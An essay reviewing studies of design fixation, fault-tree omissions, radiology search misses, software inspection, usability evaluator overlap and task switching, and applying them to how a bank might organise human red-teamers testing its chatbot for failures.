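Encouraging students to copy increased copying, but discouraging them did not reliably reduce it. With the telescopic bicycle, students forbidden to copy used the example's features more often than students given no instruction, though the researchers found no overall difference between the discouraged groups and the group with no instruction.

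This is weaker evidence against warnings than it appears. Students who saw the example without any instruction used its physical features about as often as students who had never seen it (11 versus 12 percent, and 36 versus 36 percent), so there was no extra copying of those features for a warning to prevent.

Seeing an example instead led students to focus on bicycles in general. Without an example, 40 percent of ideas were for something other than a bicycle, such as a new means of transport or a way to control people's height. With one, the share fell to between 5 and 16 percent. Students who saw the modular bicycle had about one idea fewer on average than those who saw no example, and ideas that weren't bicycles made up about 0.8 of that difference. The instructions concerned the example's features, so a student could follow them fully and still draw another bicycle.

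Some students may even have avoided the example's central mechanism. Those who saw the telescopic bicycle proposed fewer telescopic designs and more modular ones than those who saw the modular bicycle. Similarly, a red-teamer who reads a report of the chatbot mocking a customer's accent might avoid accents and file a report about it mocking a customer's age, which involves a different input but the same failure type.

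Two features of the experiment could exaggerate the effect. The researchers introduced the drawing as an example of how students should present their ideas, which may have suggested that they wanted bicycles. Students who saw no drawing also wrote many of their ideas in words alone, which takes less time than sketching. In *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018) had found that people who saw no example recorded more ideas in less detail in two of three earlier datasets. Part of the usual fall in the number of ideas after seeing an example may therefore reflect the time people spend drawing.

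The format of an example may also affect which ideas people record. A way of controlling people's height is hard to sketch, so people shown a sketch as an example might not record that idea. Similarly, a sample report that consists of one rude reply might discourage red-teamers from reporting that the chatbot gives worse answers in Polish, which they could show only by comparing several conversations.

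People may find it easier to avoid an example if they can still see it. Perttula and Liikkanen cite a study by Landau and colleagues in which people conformed less when the experimenters helped them keep track of where ideas came from, for instance by leaving the examples in view. The bank could try keeping its sample report on screen next to the form for new reports.

### Teaching people about fixation

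Howard and colleagues tested whether people fixate less once they know about fixation. Twelve teams of four master's students spent twenty minutes on each of Jansson and Smith's three problems, and every problem came with a flawed example. Different teams took the problems in different orders. After the first problem, they heard a lecture of about 25 minutes on fixation. After the second, they learned the Bad Ideas method, in which people invent terrible ideas, work out what is wrong with them, and turn them into good ones.

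The results below come from the counts for each team:

| Problem | Faults copied before the lecture | After the lecture | After learning the Bad Ideas method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring cup | 30 in 27 designs (1.11) | 27 in 34 (0.79) | 22 in 20 (1.10) |
| Coffee cup | 11 in 24 (0.46) | 10 in 31 (0.32) | 12 in 22 (0.55) |
| Bicycle rack | 35 in 35 (1.00) | 11 in 24 (0.46) | 22 in 38 (0.58) |
| All three | 76 in 86 (0.88) | 48 in 89 (0.54) | 56 in 80 (0.70) |

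Students copied less on all three problems after the lecture, and the overall drop was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Howard and colleagues conclude that students who understand fixation can find their own ways to avoid it.

The experiment can't establish that the lecture reduced copying, because every team heard it. Teams might have copied less in the second session because they had practised. The students also counted the faults in their own designs at the end of the day, after learning what fixation was and which faults the researchers expected to find. Some may have been reluctant to find those faults in work they did after the lecture.

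Even if the lecture helped, the benefit may have been brief. In the last session, copying rose back to or above its original level on two of the three problems, although the students had heard the lecture barely an hour earlier. They may have been tired, or the new method may have distracted them. An organiser could get a clearer answer by giving a randomly chosen half of the red-teamers a lecture on fixation and the others an unrelated lecture of the same length.

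### Experts who see an example

Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010), in *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design Faculty*, tested a group made up mostly of engineering professors who teach and study design, and who ought therefore to be hard to fixate. At a workshop on innovation, participants had 45 minutes to design a device for shelling peanuts without electricity in places such as Haiti and West Africa. There was a prize for the most solutions.

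The analysis covered 31 people, randomly assigned to three groups. Nine saw only the problem. Twelve also saw an example, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells. The press was complicated, expensive and likely to damage the nuts, and the researchers expected participants to recognise these faults. The other ten saw the same example and a page of help. The page listed the functions the device had to perform, analogies such as plucking and peeling, natural sources of energy, and the result of a rough calculation.

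Participants who saw only the example had fewer ideas than those who saw no example, and used more of the example's features. A larger share of their designs had petrol engines. The group with the page of help reused fewer of the example's features than the group with the example alone, but that difference was less certain (p = 0.08).

The page may have helped by giving people other places to look for ideas. Its list of energy sources named wind, sun, running water and animals, and left out petrol. A red-teaming organiser might similarly attach a list of neglected failure types to a sample report, instead of a warning about fixation. But no group saw the page without the example, so the page might help anyone trying to think of ideas, whether or not an example has fixated them.

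Participants knew the example had influenced them, but misjudged how. Those who saw only the example tended to think it had helped, though it had reduced their output. Red-teamers who say they find sample reports useful may be making the same mistake, so an organiser would learn more by comparing their reports with those of people who saw no sample than by relying on their opinions.

Viswanathan and Linsey repeated the experiment with 19 final-year engineering students and compared them with the professors. The professors had more ideas than the students in all three conditions. Viswanathan and Linsey also conclude that the professors fixated more, because the example increased copying among the professors but not measurably among the students.

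The first finding is much stronger than the second. The number of copied features did not differ significantly between professors and students, and each student group had only six or seven people. Students who had not seen the example also used most of its features, which left little room for the example to increase copying. Different people scored the two sets of designs. Viswanathan and Linsey found 55 percent disagreement between the scorers on copied features and acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

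Expertise can also narrow a search, even without an example. Viswanathan and Linsey describe a 1998 study in which Jennifer Wiley gave people a remote association task, where they had to find a word that links several apparently unrelated words. Baseball experts offered baseball terms more often than other people did, and performed worse. Wiley suggested that novices use their knowledge more flexibly.

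A security specialist may still find more failures than a novice after reading a sample report, just as the professors had more ideas than the students even after seeing the peanut press. The bank would then be right to hire the specialist. Because experts are also susceptible to examples, it might also be right to withhold the sample report until the specialist had tried their own ideas.

### From inventing a product to finding a fault

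Designers' tendency to stay within an example's broad category seems the finding most likely to apply to red-teaming. Students who saw a bicycle drew bicycles too, even when they didn't copy its parts. The bank should check whether its red-teamers stay with the failure type in a sample report, as well as whether they copy its wording. The bank also has reason to test its samples on the people who will use them, because the effect of an example seems to vary with the reader's profession.

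The gains in quality are less likely to carry over to red-teaming. Perttula and Liikkanen point out that a designer may deliberately reuse part of an earlier solution and make progress on the rest. For example, a designer who copies a good hinge has more time to improve the lid. A bank that already knows its chatbot insults customers gains little from finding another insult, unless its engineers need to learn how far the problem extends. But a red-teamer can borrow a way of questioning the chatbot to find a new failure type. Researchers who study copying in red-teaming should therefore record separately whether people repeat the method and whether they repeat the failure type.

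Red-teamers also get quicker feedback than designers. A chatbot replies within seconds, whereas people in these experiments drew their ideas on paper and nobody built the designs to test them. If a copied attack fails, the red-teamer has a reason to try something else, though many of Luchins's participants found no other method when their usual one stopped working. If the attack succeeds, the red-teamer is rewarded for copying, and the example's influence could grow.

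Red-teaming may also last for days or weeks, far longer than the ten minutes the Cambridge students had. Perttula and Liikkanen report that in one of their experiments people had fewer but more novel ideas as the session went on. An example's influence might therefore wear off in a long project. But long practice with one successful attack could create a mental set that a short experiment would not reveal.

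Design problems have no fixed set of answers, so these experiments can't measure coverage, the share of possible answers a person finds. A researcher can measure coverage by planting a known number of faults, such as twelve, in a document, a program or an X-ray image and counting how many each person finds.

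## Studies of people who look for faults in other fields

### Causes missing from a list

Engineers assess nuclear reactors and other complex machines using fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways a system could fail. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when part of a tree is missing.

Participants looked at a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism), with more specific causes under each, and a seventh branch for all other problems. They estimated how many of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Other groups saw trees without three of the named branches. Cars could still fail for the missing reasons, so these groups should have moved those failures to "all other problems":

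| Branches removed | Failures those branches had in the full tree | "All other problems" should have been | "All other problems" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.8 |
| Starting system, ignition, mischief | 39.0 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 53.3 | 61.1 | 22.7 |

People moved only 16 percent of the missing failures in one case and 28 percent in the other. They assigned the rest to the branches they could see. For example, the number of failures they attributed to the battery rose from 26 to 43 when the other main causes were removed from the page.

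Car mechanics also underestimated what was missing when three branches were removed from the tree, increasing "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, report that the mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience and describe them as about as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople, although their result looks better than the other participants'. The paper also reports that people who judged the tree's completeness directly gave similar answers whether they saw all of it or a version with half the causes deleted.

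Doctors similarly give possible diagnoses less weight when a list doesn't name them. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 percent on average. The other half saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent, although the two figures cover the same illnesses. They estimated the probability of gastroenteritis at 16 percent, compared with 31 percent among the doctors who saw the shorter list.

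A short list can change what people do as well as what they believe. In another of the experiments, 148 medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache. When the case notes named five possible diagnoses, 32 percent recommended a brain scan, compared with 20 percent when the notes named only sinusitis.

People may neglect unlisted causes because they can't think of them, because they trust the list's author to have included everything important, or because they are unsure what a vague heading covers. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They found that difficulty thinking of unlisted causes was a broad threat to people's estimates, and that ambiguous headings added to it.

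Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four averages added up to 164 percent. The outcomes were lengths of life, so the physicians had nothing obscure to forget, yet each outcome seemed more likely to those who were asked about it.

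Lists of AI harms have the same form as a fault tree, and often end with "other" as well. Suppose the bank gives its red-teamers a list with insults, wrong fees, leaked addresses and "other". If the bank's manager reasons as the mechanics did, the manager will think the list is nearly complete and may end the search once reports cover the three named types. The experiments apply most directly to the manager's judgment, because participants judged how likely various faults were and did not search for any. A red-teamer who thinks "other" is nearly empty would have little reason to explore it, but this is an inference.

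Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch of a fault tree more important when it was presented as two separate branches. A harm list with five kinds of offensive language and a single entry for bad financial advice may therefore make offensive language seem the bigger problem, regardless of how the chatbot behaves.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking broad categories into specific possibilities. The bank could replace "other" with entries such as unapproved loans and worse answers in Polish. That would help with failures that somebody at the bank has already imagined, but the list would still omit any that nobody has thought of.

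### Second findings that radiologists miss

A radiologist who finds one abnormality in an image is sometimes more likely to miss another. Radiologists named this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that they stop looking because they are satisfied with what they have found. Many psychologists now prefer "subsequent search misses", which doesn't imply a cause.

To show that the first finding caused readers to miss the second abnormality, researchers have to rule out that the second was just hard to see. The early experiments did this by adding an artificial nodule to chest X-rays that already contained a real abnormality and having readers examine the images with and without the nodule. The real abnormality was identical in both versions, so any drop in how well readers detected it must have come from the nodule.

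Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, found a substantial drop in readers' accuracy. When they pooled the readers' results, the drop was significant on one measure (p = 0.047) but narrowly missed the usual threshold on another (p = 0.080).

In later laboratory experiments, researchers could control how many targets each image contained. In one experiment on breast imaging, participants searched for up to two masses per image. Experts made these errors at a rate of 14.2 percent, compared with 30.7 percent for novices. Experts also correctly left 76.7 percent of the images without a mass unmarked, compared with 44.5 percent for novices. Expertise appears to help radiologists avoid these errors, unlike in the peanut-sheller experiments, where an example influenced professors at least as much as students. Radiologists spend years practising on images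 that may contain several abnormalities, whereas engineering professors don't usually practise ignoring examples.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss the second target, and the disagreement matters because only one of the proposed causes is fixation. An annotator might read a long conversation in which a bank's chatbot insults a customer near the start and misstates a fee near the end, and record only the insult. They may have stopped reading after the insult. They may have read to the end but were now looking for rudeness. Or they may have been looking for every kind of failure, but had less attention left because they were still keeping the insult in mind.

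The original theory was that people miss a second target because they stop searching early, but this has not held up well as a full explanation. Timing studies found that radiologists usually keep searching after their first finding. Expectations about what is left to find also matter. In *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues varied how often images contained two targets. They found a robust satisfaction-of-search effect whose size changed with that frequency as they had predicted, and concluded that the frequency contributes substantially to second-target misses. If second targets are rare, people have good reason to put less effort into looking for one.

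The best evidence for a bias towards the type just found comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in X-rayed luggage. Biggs, Adamo and colleagues (2015) analysed its records in *Examining perceptual and conceptual set biases in multiple-target visual search*. Players missed a second item far less often when it was identical to the first. They were also more likely to find a second item that looked like the first or belonged to a related category, such as another weapon after a gun.

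In *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search*, Cain and Mitroff (2013) found evidence for depleted attention. People found more second targets when the first one vanished or changed to a conspicuous colour after they clicked on it, but not when it was swapped for an ordinary distractor. The researchers infer that keeping track of found targets uses up working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. A vanished or coloured target no longer needs tracking, but one that has turned into a distractor still does.

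These causes can operate together, but the effect does not appear in every setting. *Going on with false beliefs* (2014), a study of mammography, calls the effect elusive for this reason. It also questions the central claim of the standard account, that finding one abnormality suppresses the recognition of others.

Only the bias towards the type just found counts as fixation, because it is the only explanation in which a known failure narrows what people look for. If the bank's annotators have this bias, one who has recorded an insult will notice a second insult more readily than a wrong fee. An annotator who has stopped reading would miss both, and one whose attention is depleted would do worse on both. The bank could test this by planting either a second insult or a wrong fee in conversations that already contain an insult, then choose a remedy based on the results. More time won't help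 someone who is reading attentively for the wrong thing, and software that greys out passages an annotator has already marked may only help if memory is the obstacle.

Annotators resemble radiologists fairly closely, because both examine finished material whose faults are already present. The radiology results are weaker evidence about red-teamers, who have to cause a second failure before anyone can notice it.

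### Tests that confirm the specification

Software testers often work from a specification, a document that describes what a program should do. Suppose that, under the bank's specification, the transfer form should accept amounts from $1 to $1,000. A tester could enter $50, $400 and $900 to check that the form accepts valid amounts, or $0, $1,001 and the word "ten" to check that it refuses invalid entries. Psychologists call a preference for the first kind of check a positive test strategy.

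*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with varying expertise tested software. The experiments provided substantial evidence of the positive test strategy, which earlier researchers had mostly demonstrated with abstract puzzles. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994), people talked aloud while testing, and their comments suggested that the specification determined which ideas they thought to test.

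In *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias in functional software testing*, Salman, Turhan and Vegas (2019) had 42 graduate students design test cases, some under time pressure. The students wrote significantly more tests that conformed to the specification than tests that went against it, but time pressure did not increase the imbalance. Giving testers more time may therefore not change what they test, although a study of 42 people could miss a modest effect.

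Confirming tests can reveal serious faults. For example, only a confirming test would show that a form rejects a valid transfer of $400. Leventhal and colleagues conclude that the bias toward such tests may seriously harm the quality of testing, but the share of confirming tests measures that harm only indirectly. A better measure would be the number of planted faults that testers miss because they never try an invalid input. These experiments also cannot show how people would have tested without a specification, since a tester needs some account of what the program should do.

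Red-teamers are supposed to make the system fail, but they can still test their own theories by trying only cases that would confirm them. Suppose a red-teamer suspects that the bank's chatbot becomes rude when customers are rude to it. If they try thirty rude customers and get thirty insults, the theory looks solid. They won't learn that the chatbot also insults polite customers unless they try one, and their theory predicts no failure there. A harm list could have a similar effect to a specification. If insults are on the list, red-teamers may check many kinds of insult and never examine a polite reply that contains a wrong fee.

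### How little evaluators overlap

The faults one person misses matter less if a colleague finds them. Some of the best data on how often that happens comes from usability testing, in which evaluators look for features of a product that confuse or obstruct its users.

*The Evaluator Effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2001) reviews 11 studies in which evaluators stepped through a task as a user would, checked a product against design principles, or watched users think aloud. It measures agreement between two evaluators as the number of problems both found, divided by the number at least one found. If one evaluator finds ten problems, another finds eight, and three are on both lists, agreement is 3 out of 15, or 20 percent.

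Average agreement between evaluators ranged from 5 to 65 percent. It was imperfect for experienced evaluators as well as novices, and for severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. In an earlier experiment by Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), four evaluators watched the same videotapes of four users and found 93 problems between them. Of these, 20 percent were found by all four evaluators and 46 percent by only one. Each evaluator also picked the ten most severe problems from the combined list, and no problem was picked by all four.

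It is tempting to conclude that the evaluators had different expertise or habits. But interchangeable evaluators would disagree too. Suppose two evaluators each have the same probability *p* of noticing any given problem, and luck decides which ones they notice. Both find a problem with probability p², and at least one finds it with probability 2p − p². Their expected agreement is therefore about

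p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

If two evaluators each notice half the problems, their agreement is only 33 percent. The full range of agreement in the review, from 5 to 65 percent, could come from interchangeable evaluators who notice between 10 and 79 percent of the problems.

The videotape experiment shows that luck was not the only factor, because problems also differed in how easy they were to notice. In the experiment, 46 percent of the problems were found by only one of the four evaluators, and 20 percent were found by all four. If the evaluators were interchangeable and all problems were equally easy to notice, that 46 percent would imply that all four found only about 2 percent. Some problems were evidently obvious to everyone, while many others were easy to miss. This pattern could arise even if the evaluators themselves did not differ.

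Having the same people evaluate the product again, after they have forgotten the details, could show whether their lists of problems differ because of luck or habit. If someone's second list differs from their first as much as it differs from a colleague's, a colleague adds little more than a second attempt by the same person would. But if each person keeps finding the same kinds of problem, a colleague with different habits is more useful than a second attempt.

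### Newcomers and returning bug hunters

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report security flaws in an organisation's software, and public programmes are open to almost anyone. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied 35 public programmes in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?* They found that a hunter's chance of discovering another flaw in the same programme falls quickly with each discovery, and that a programme can hardly raise its rewards fast enough to compensate. Hunters therefore have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where easy flaws remain. Organisations, however, gain by attracting as many hunters as possible, because a larger crowd brings more expertise.

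If each person's returns diminish, a newcomer may be worth more to a programme than another month from a returning hunter. Fixation would explain this pattern, since a hunter who knows one kind of flaw would find every instance of it and then run out of ideas, while a newcomer would look for a different kind. But hunters may also stop because they have found everything their skills allow, or because a new programme pays better for the same effort. These records don't show which explanation is correct, because hunters chose which programmes to join and when to leave.

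The way programmes pay also limits the comparison with the bank. They typically reward only the first person to report a flaw, which gives hunters a reason to avoid each other's findings. Red-teamers paid a flat rate per failure don't have that reason. The rule discourages duplicate reports more than narrow searching, because a hunter can still earn a second reward by finding the same kind of flaw on another page of the same website.

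To learn whether newcomers broaden a search, researchers would need to sort the flaws by type. They could then count how many reports from newcomers and how many from returning hunters, filed in the same programme and the same week, covered a type that nobody had reported before. Matching the week would matter because newcomers who join at a programme's launch have more easy flaws to find.

### More people or different people

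Adding a content moderator to a team of security testers changes two things at once. The team gets another person, and it gets a different kind of person. Suppose the bank's chatbot has six security failures and six content failures. Each security tester has a 50 percent chance of finding any given security failure and a 10 percent chance of finding any given content failure, and moderators have the reverse. If they work independently, the group formula from the discussion of shared favourites gives these results:

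| Team | Expected failure types found (of 12) |
|---|---|
| One security tester | 3.6 |
| Two security testers | 5.6 |
| One security tester and one moderator | 6.6 |
| Four security testers | 7.7 |
| Two security testers and two moderators | 9.6 |

If the bank adds two moderators to its two security testers, the expected number of types rises by 3.9. Adding two more security testers instead would raise it by 2.0, so only about 1.9 of the gain comes from the moderators' different skills (differences are calculated from unrounded totals). Comparing a mixed team with a smaller uniform one exaggerates the benefit of mixing, here by a factor of two.

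The benefit also depends on how good the additional people are. If the moderators had only a 20 percent chance of finding each content failure and a 5 percent chance of finding each security failure, the mixed team of four would find 7.5 types on average, slightly fewer than four security testers. In a 1992 study by Jakob Nielsen of an automated telephone banking service, novices found 22 percent of the usability problems on average, usability specialists found 41 percent, and specialists who also had experience with that kind of system found 60 percent. Replacing two novices with two of these double specialists would greatly improve a team's results, but most of the improvement might come from skill and very little from variety.

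Hertzum and Jacobsen recommend using several evaluators, and their evidence supports that advice. The evidence does not establish that the evaluators should come from different professions, because the formula for interchangeable evaluators predicts a gain just from adding more of them. For the same reason, the bounty records support inviting more hunters but do not show how much of the gain comes from variety among the hunters.

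The bank could measure the two effects separately by randomly forming many teams of four, some all security testers, some all moderators and some half and half, with equal time and pay. It could say that mixing beats hiring the better group only if the mixed teams found more failure types than either kind of uniform team. Team members should search separately and pool their reports afterwards, since sharing ideas can narrow a group's search.

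## Experiments that divide the search or rotate the searcher

A bank that can't change its red-teamers' habits can still change where they look. It could divide the search by giving each person a different area for the whole project, such as fees, privacy or conversations in Polish. Or it could rotate the searchers by moving everyone to a new area on a schedule. (Parameterised instructions divide the search more finely, with a new assignment for every attempt.)

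Dividing the search and rotating the searchers are easy to confuse because both start from a list of areas. Division ensures that somebody examines an area such as fees, even if that person always examines it in the same way. Rotation brings people with other habits to the same area and may also help each person drop an idea they have been repeating.

Suppose the bank's chatbot has 20 failure types, four in each of five areas, and five red-teamers have five days. If each takes one area and finds half of its types, together they find 10. Whether rotating them through the areas would find more depends on why they miss the other 10.

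If habit is the reason, a person who overlooks a failure type on Monday will overlook it all week. Five people with unrelated habits could each spend one day in every area, and they would miss a type only if all five overlooked it. The expected number found is then 20 × (1 − 0.5^5), or 19.4, provided that a day is long enough for each person to find whatever their habits allow. If luck is the reason, one person searching for five days finds as many types, on average, as five people searching for one day each, so the expected number stays at 10. If each of the four moves between areas takes half a day, only three days of searching remain per area, and that number falls to 20 × (1 − 0.5^(3/5)), or 6.8.

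### Giving each reviewer one class of fault

The most direct tests of dividing the search come from software inspection, in which reviewers read a program's specification and look for mistakes such as a missing requirement. Porter, Votta and Basili ran the original experiment with 48 graduate students and published it in 1995. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, by Porter and Votta, describes a repeat with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies.

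Teams of three inspected two specifications, one for a water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in one and 26 in the other, none of them planted. Reviewers read alone for up to two hours, then met to combine their findings. Every reviewer had a general list of fault classes, and some teams had nothing else. In other teams, all three members also had the same checklist of detailed questions. In the remaining teams, each member followed a different procedure, called a scenario, for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

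The teams found these average shares of the known faults:

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reading | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Shared checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Separate scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Across both documents, student teams using scenarios found 51 percent of the faults and professional teams using them found 38 percent, compared with 35 and 21 percent for the other teams. The checklist did not help students or professionals, and professionals who used it did worse than those who read freely.

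The professional result comes from only four scenario inspections by three teams. Teams that had learned the scenarios could not go back to another method, so 11 of the 15 scenario inspections by students and professionals took place in the second round, when reviewers had more practice. But practice doesn't seem to explain the gain, because detection rates did not differ significantly between rounds.

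Telling reviewers to look for one class of fault did not make them overlook the others in the student experiment, according to *Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000). Scenario reviewers found more of the faults their scenarios targeted, and found other faults at about the same rate as reviewers using the other methods.

It is less clear that division caused the gain. A scenario gives a reviewer both a smaller area and a procedure for searching it. Three reviewers who all used the same scenario might have improved as much on its class of fault, and three who had separate areas but no procedure might not have improved at all. The experiment included neither kind of team. A bank that tells one red-teamer to cover fees copies the assignment but leaves out the procedure, which may have caused the gain.

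Meetings produced no net gain. In meetings, professional teams noticed an average of 5.0 percent of the faults for the first time, but failed to record another 6.7 percent that a member had already found. The bank could merge its red-teamers' lists without holding a meeting.

### Replications in other countries

Researchers in Italy, Scotland and Sweden repeated the comparison with the same two specifications. Regnell and colleagues summarise the results:

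| Experiment | Participants | Did scenarios increase detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland (the original) | 48 students | Yes |
| Lucent | 18 professionals | Yes |
| Bari | 30 at a university | No |
| Linköping | 24 at a university | No |
| Strathclyde | 50 at a university | Only for cruise control |

In *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, the Bari team of Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio used materials supplied by the original researchers and found no evidence that scenarios helped. Reviewers who used scenarios did no better even on the faults the scenarios targeted, so the overall result wasn't due to losses on other faults cancelling out a gain on these.

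Hayes's 1999 meta-analysis confirmed that results varied too much between experiments to treat them as estimates of a single effect. Hayes suggested that participants in the American experiments knew the specification's notation better and that cruise control was more common in American cars, but could not test either explanation with the data. Another difference is that Porter and Votta took part in both experiments with a clear gain. People who design a procedure may teach it better than anyone else, or may be more likely to get the result they expect.

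If familiarity matters, the bank should be careful about assigning people to areas they don't know. A scenario for finding faulty loan offers won't help a red-teamer who can't tell a faulty offer from a sound one.

### Different viewpoints, the same faults

Reviewers can also divide a search by viewpoint. In perspective-based reading, one person reads a specification as a future user, another as a designer and a third as a tester. Each viewpoint is supposed to reveal different faults.

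Regnell and colleagues tested that assumption with 30 master's students at Lund University. Ten students took each viewpoint and modelled the system with a technique specific to it. Half of each group read a specification for a cash machine and half read one for a parking garage. The viewpoints did not differ significantly in how many faults the students found or in which ones.

Their tables record which of the 15 parking-garage readers found each of the 30 known faults, so we can calculate how many faults every possible three-person team would have found. On average, one reader found 7.0 faults, and a team of three would have found about twice as many, 14.3, whether its members shared a viewpoint or had different ones.

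Regnell and colleagues ran simulations to check whether 30 students were enough, and concluded that their test could detect relatively small differences. But it was reliable only when a viewpoint's chance of finding the faults it targeted exceeded its chance of finding other faults by more than 0.3, or by more than 0.2 when detection rates were low. The students found only about a quarter of the faults overall, so a useful difference could have been smaller than these thresholds. The experiment also provides little evidence about hiring people from different professions, because a student who reads as a tester for three hours doesn't acquire a tester's knowledge.

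The wider evidence on perspective-based reading is mixed. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments on requirements documents and found that teams using the technique did better than teams reading freely but worse than teams using a checklist. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias. If a shared checklist can match or beat separate viewpoints, the benefit over free reading may come from having any guidance at all.

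The guidance also takes time. Regnell and colleagues describe a 1998 Maryland experiment with 66 participants in which perspective-based readers found a larger share of the faults than free readers but fewer per hour. The gain in faults found was clear among people with low or medium experience but not among the most experienced. In a Trondheim experiment with 48 participants, those given more detailed instructions took longer than those given the usual ones and did not find more faults.

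### One category at a time

One person can also divide a search over time, by finishing one category before starting the next. Brainstorming research offers some support for this. Coskun and colleagues (2000) found that people produced more ideas when they received the categories of a problem one at a time rather than all at once. In another experiment, 61 groups of four people brainstormed either freely or with prompts directing them to particular topics. The directed groups produced a greater number of highly creative solutions, and creative solutions made up a larger share of their output.

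These results fit the memory account of fixation. Telling a red-teamer to spend ten minutes on fees and then ten on privacy may therefore work better than giving them a page that lists both. But the number or creativity of ideas is only a rough guide to coverage, since a person could have twenty good ideas about fees and still miss the one kind of fee error the chatbot makes.

### Switching on a schedule

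People who work through categories in order visit each one once, while those who rotate may return to a category, and the time away from it could matter as much as the new assignment.

Jackson Lu, Modupe Akinola and Malia Mason tested this in two experiments published in 2017. Participants had a fixed time to work on two creative tasks. Some had to alternate between them continually, some could switch whenever they liked, and some switched once, halfway through. One experiment used tasks with many possible answers, and the other used tasks with a correct solution. In both, the people who alternated continually did best.

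Columbia Business School's *Stop Stressing So Much about Multitasking* quotes the researchers' explanation that people who feel they are in a groove are often "generating different versions of the same basic idea", and that a forced switch interrupts them. This description fits the bank's red-teamer with forty insults fairly well.

People do not seem to realise that continual switching would help them. In follow-up studies, they overwhelmingly failed to adopt it when they could choose how to work. According to Ivy Exec's reprint of the Columbia article, participants in the original experiments who chose when to switch did so less often than those on a schedule, and the ones who switched more did better. This link between switching and success is weak evidence by itself, because inventive people may switch more often. The comparison with the scheduled group is stronger evidence, because the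 experimenters set the schedule.

Parsons and colleagues tried to replicate the finding with new participants in 2025. FORRT's *"Switching On" creativity*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists only this attempt and classes it as successful. The averages for the switching groups followed the original pattern.

The experiments support moving back and forth within a working session. Microsoft suggests considering rotating people between rounds of red-teaming, but an organiser who does so is not applying this result. A single move halfway through a project most resembles the half-and-half schedule, which did worse than continual alternation. Nobody knows, though, whether minutes in a laboratory correspond to hours or days in a red-teaming project.

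### What a break does

Rotation also gives people a break from each area. Psychologists call the benefit of setting a problem aside incubation, and they have studied it far more than task switching. Sio and Ormerod's meta-analysis of 117 studies, *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), found that breaks improved performance by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. The effect was about 0.65 on tasks with many possible answers. Red-teaming is more like these tasks than like a puzzle with one solution. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.3 puts the average person who took a break ahead of 62 percent of those who did not, and an effect of 0.65 puts them ahead of 74 percent.

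Breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand. They helped less when people spent them on a mentally demanding task, though an undemanding task was better than none. Moving a red-teamer to a new area after five minutes may therefore be too soon for the break to do much good, and attacking a chatbot in an unfamiliar area is itself demanding. A red-teamer might gain more from an hour of tidying up old reports, but the bank would have to pay for that hour, whereas an hour in a second area might also produce new failures.

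Breaks may work because people forget some of what was guiding their search. In a series of experiments, participants listed members of categories, either alternating between two categories or doing an unrelated task in between. The results suggested that people returned to a category with a slightly different idea of what belonged in it. When the unrelated task was non-verbal, the break helped only with loosely defined categories. "Ways a bank's chatbot could mislead a customer" is a very loosely defined category, so this limit may not matter much for red-teaming.

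### Costs that the experiments mostly leave out

The tasks in these creativity experiments needed little preparation, but a red-teamer moving from insults to mortgage advice may have to learn what correct mortgage advice is. Switching is also tiring. Xing and colleagues (2025) note that using several media at once strains executive functions, the mental abilities people use to plan and control their thinking, and that creativity also depends on these abilities.

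Frequent moves could also make the search shallower. Some failures appear only after a long conversation, and some take days of failed attempts to find. A red-teamer who moves every twenty minutes may find only the easy failures in each of the five areas. The creativity experiments can't show whether this happens, because nothing in their tasks took days to find. The bank could reduce the problem by letting people finish a promising line of attack before they move, but a fixated red-teamer will probably still think insults are promising after trying forty of them.

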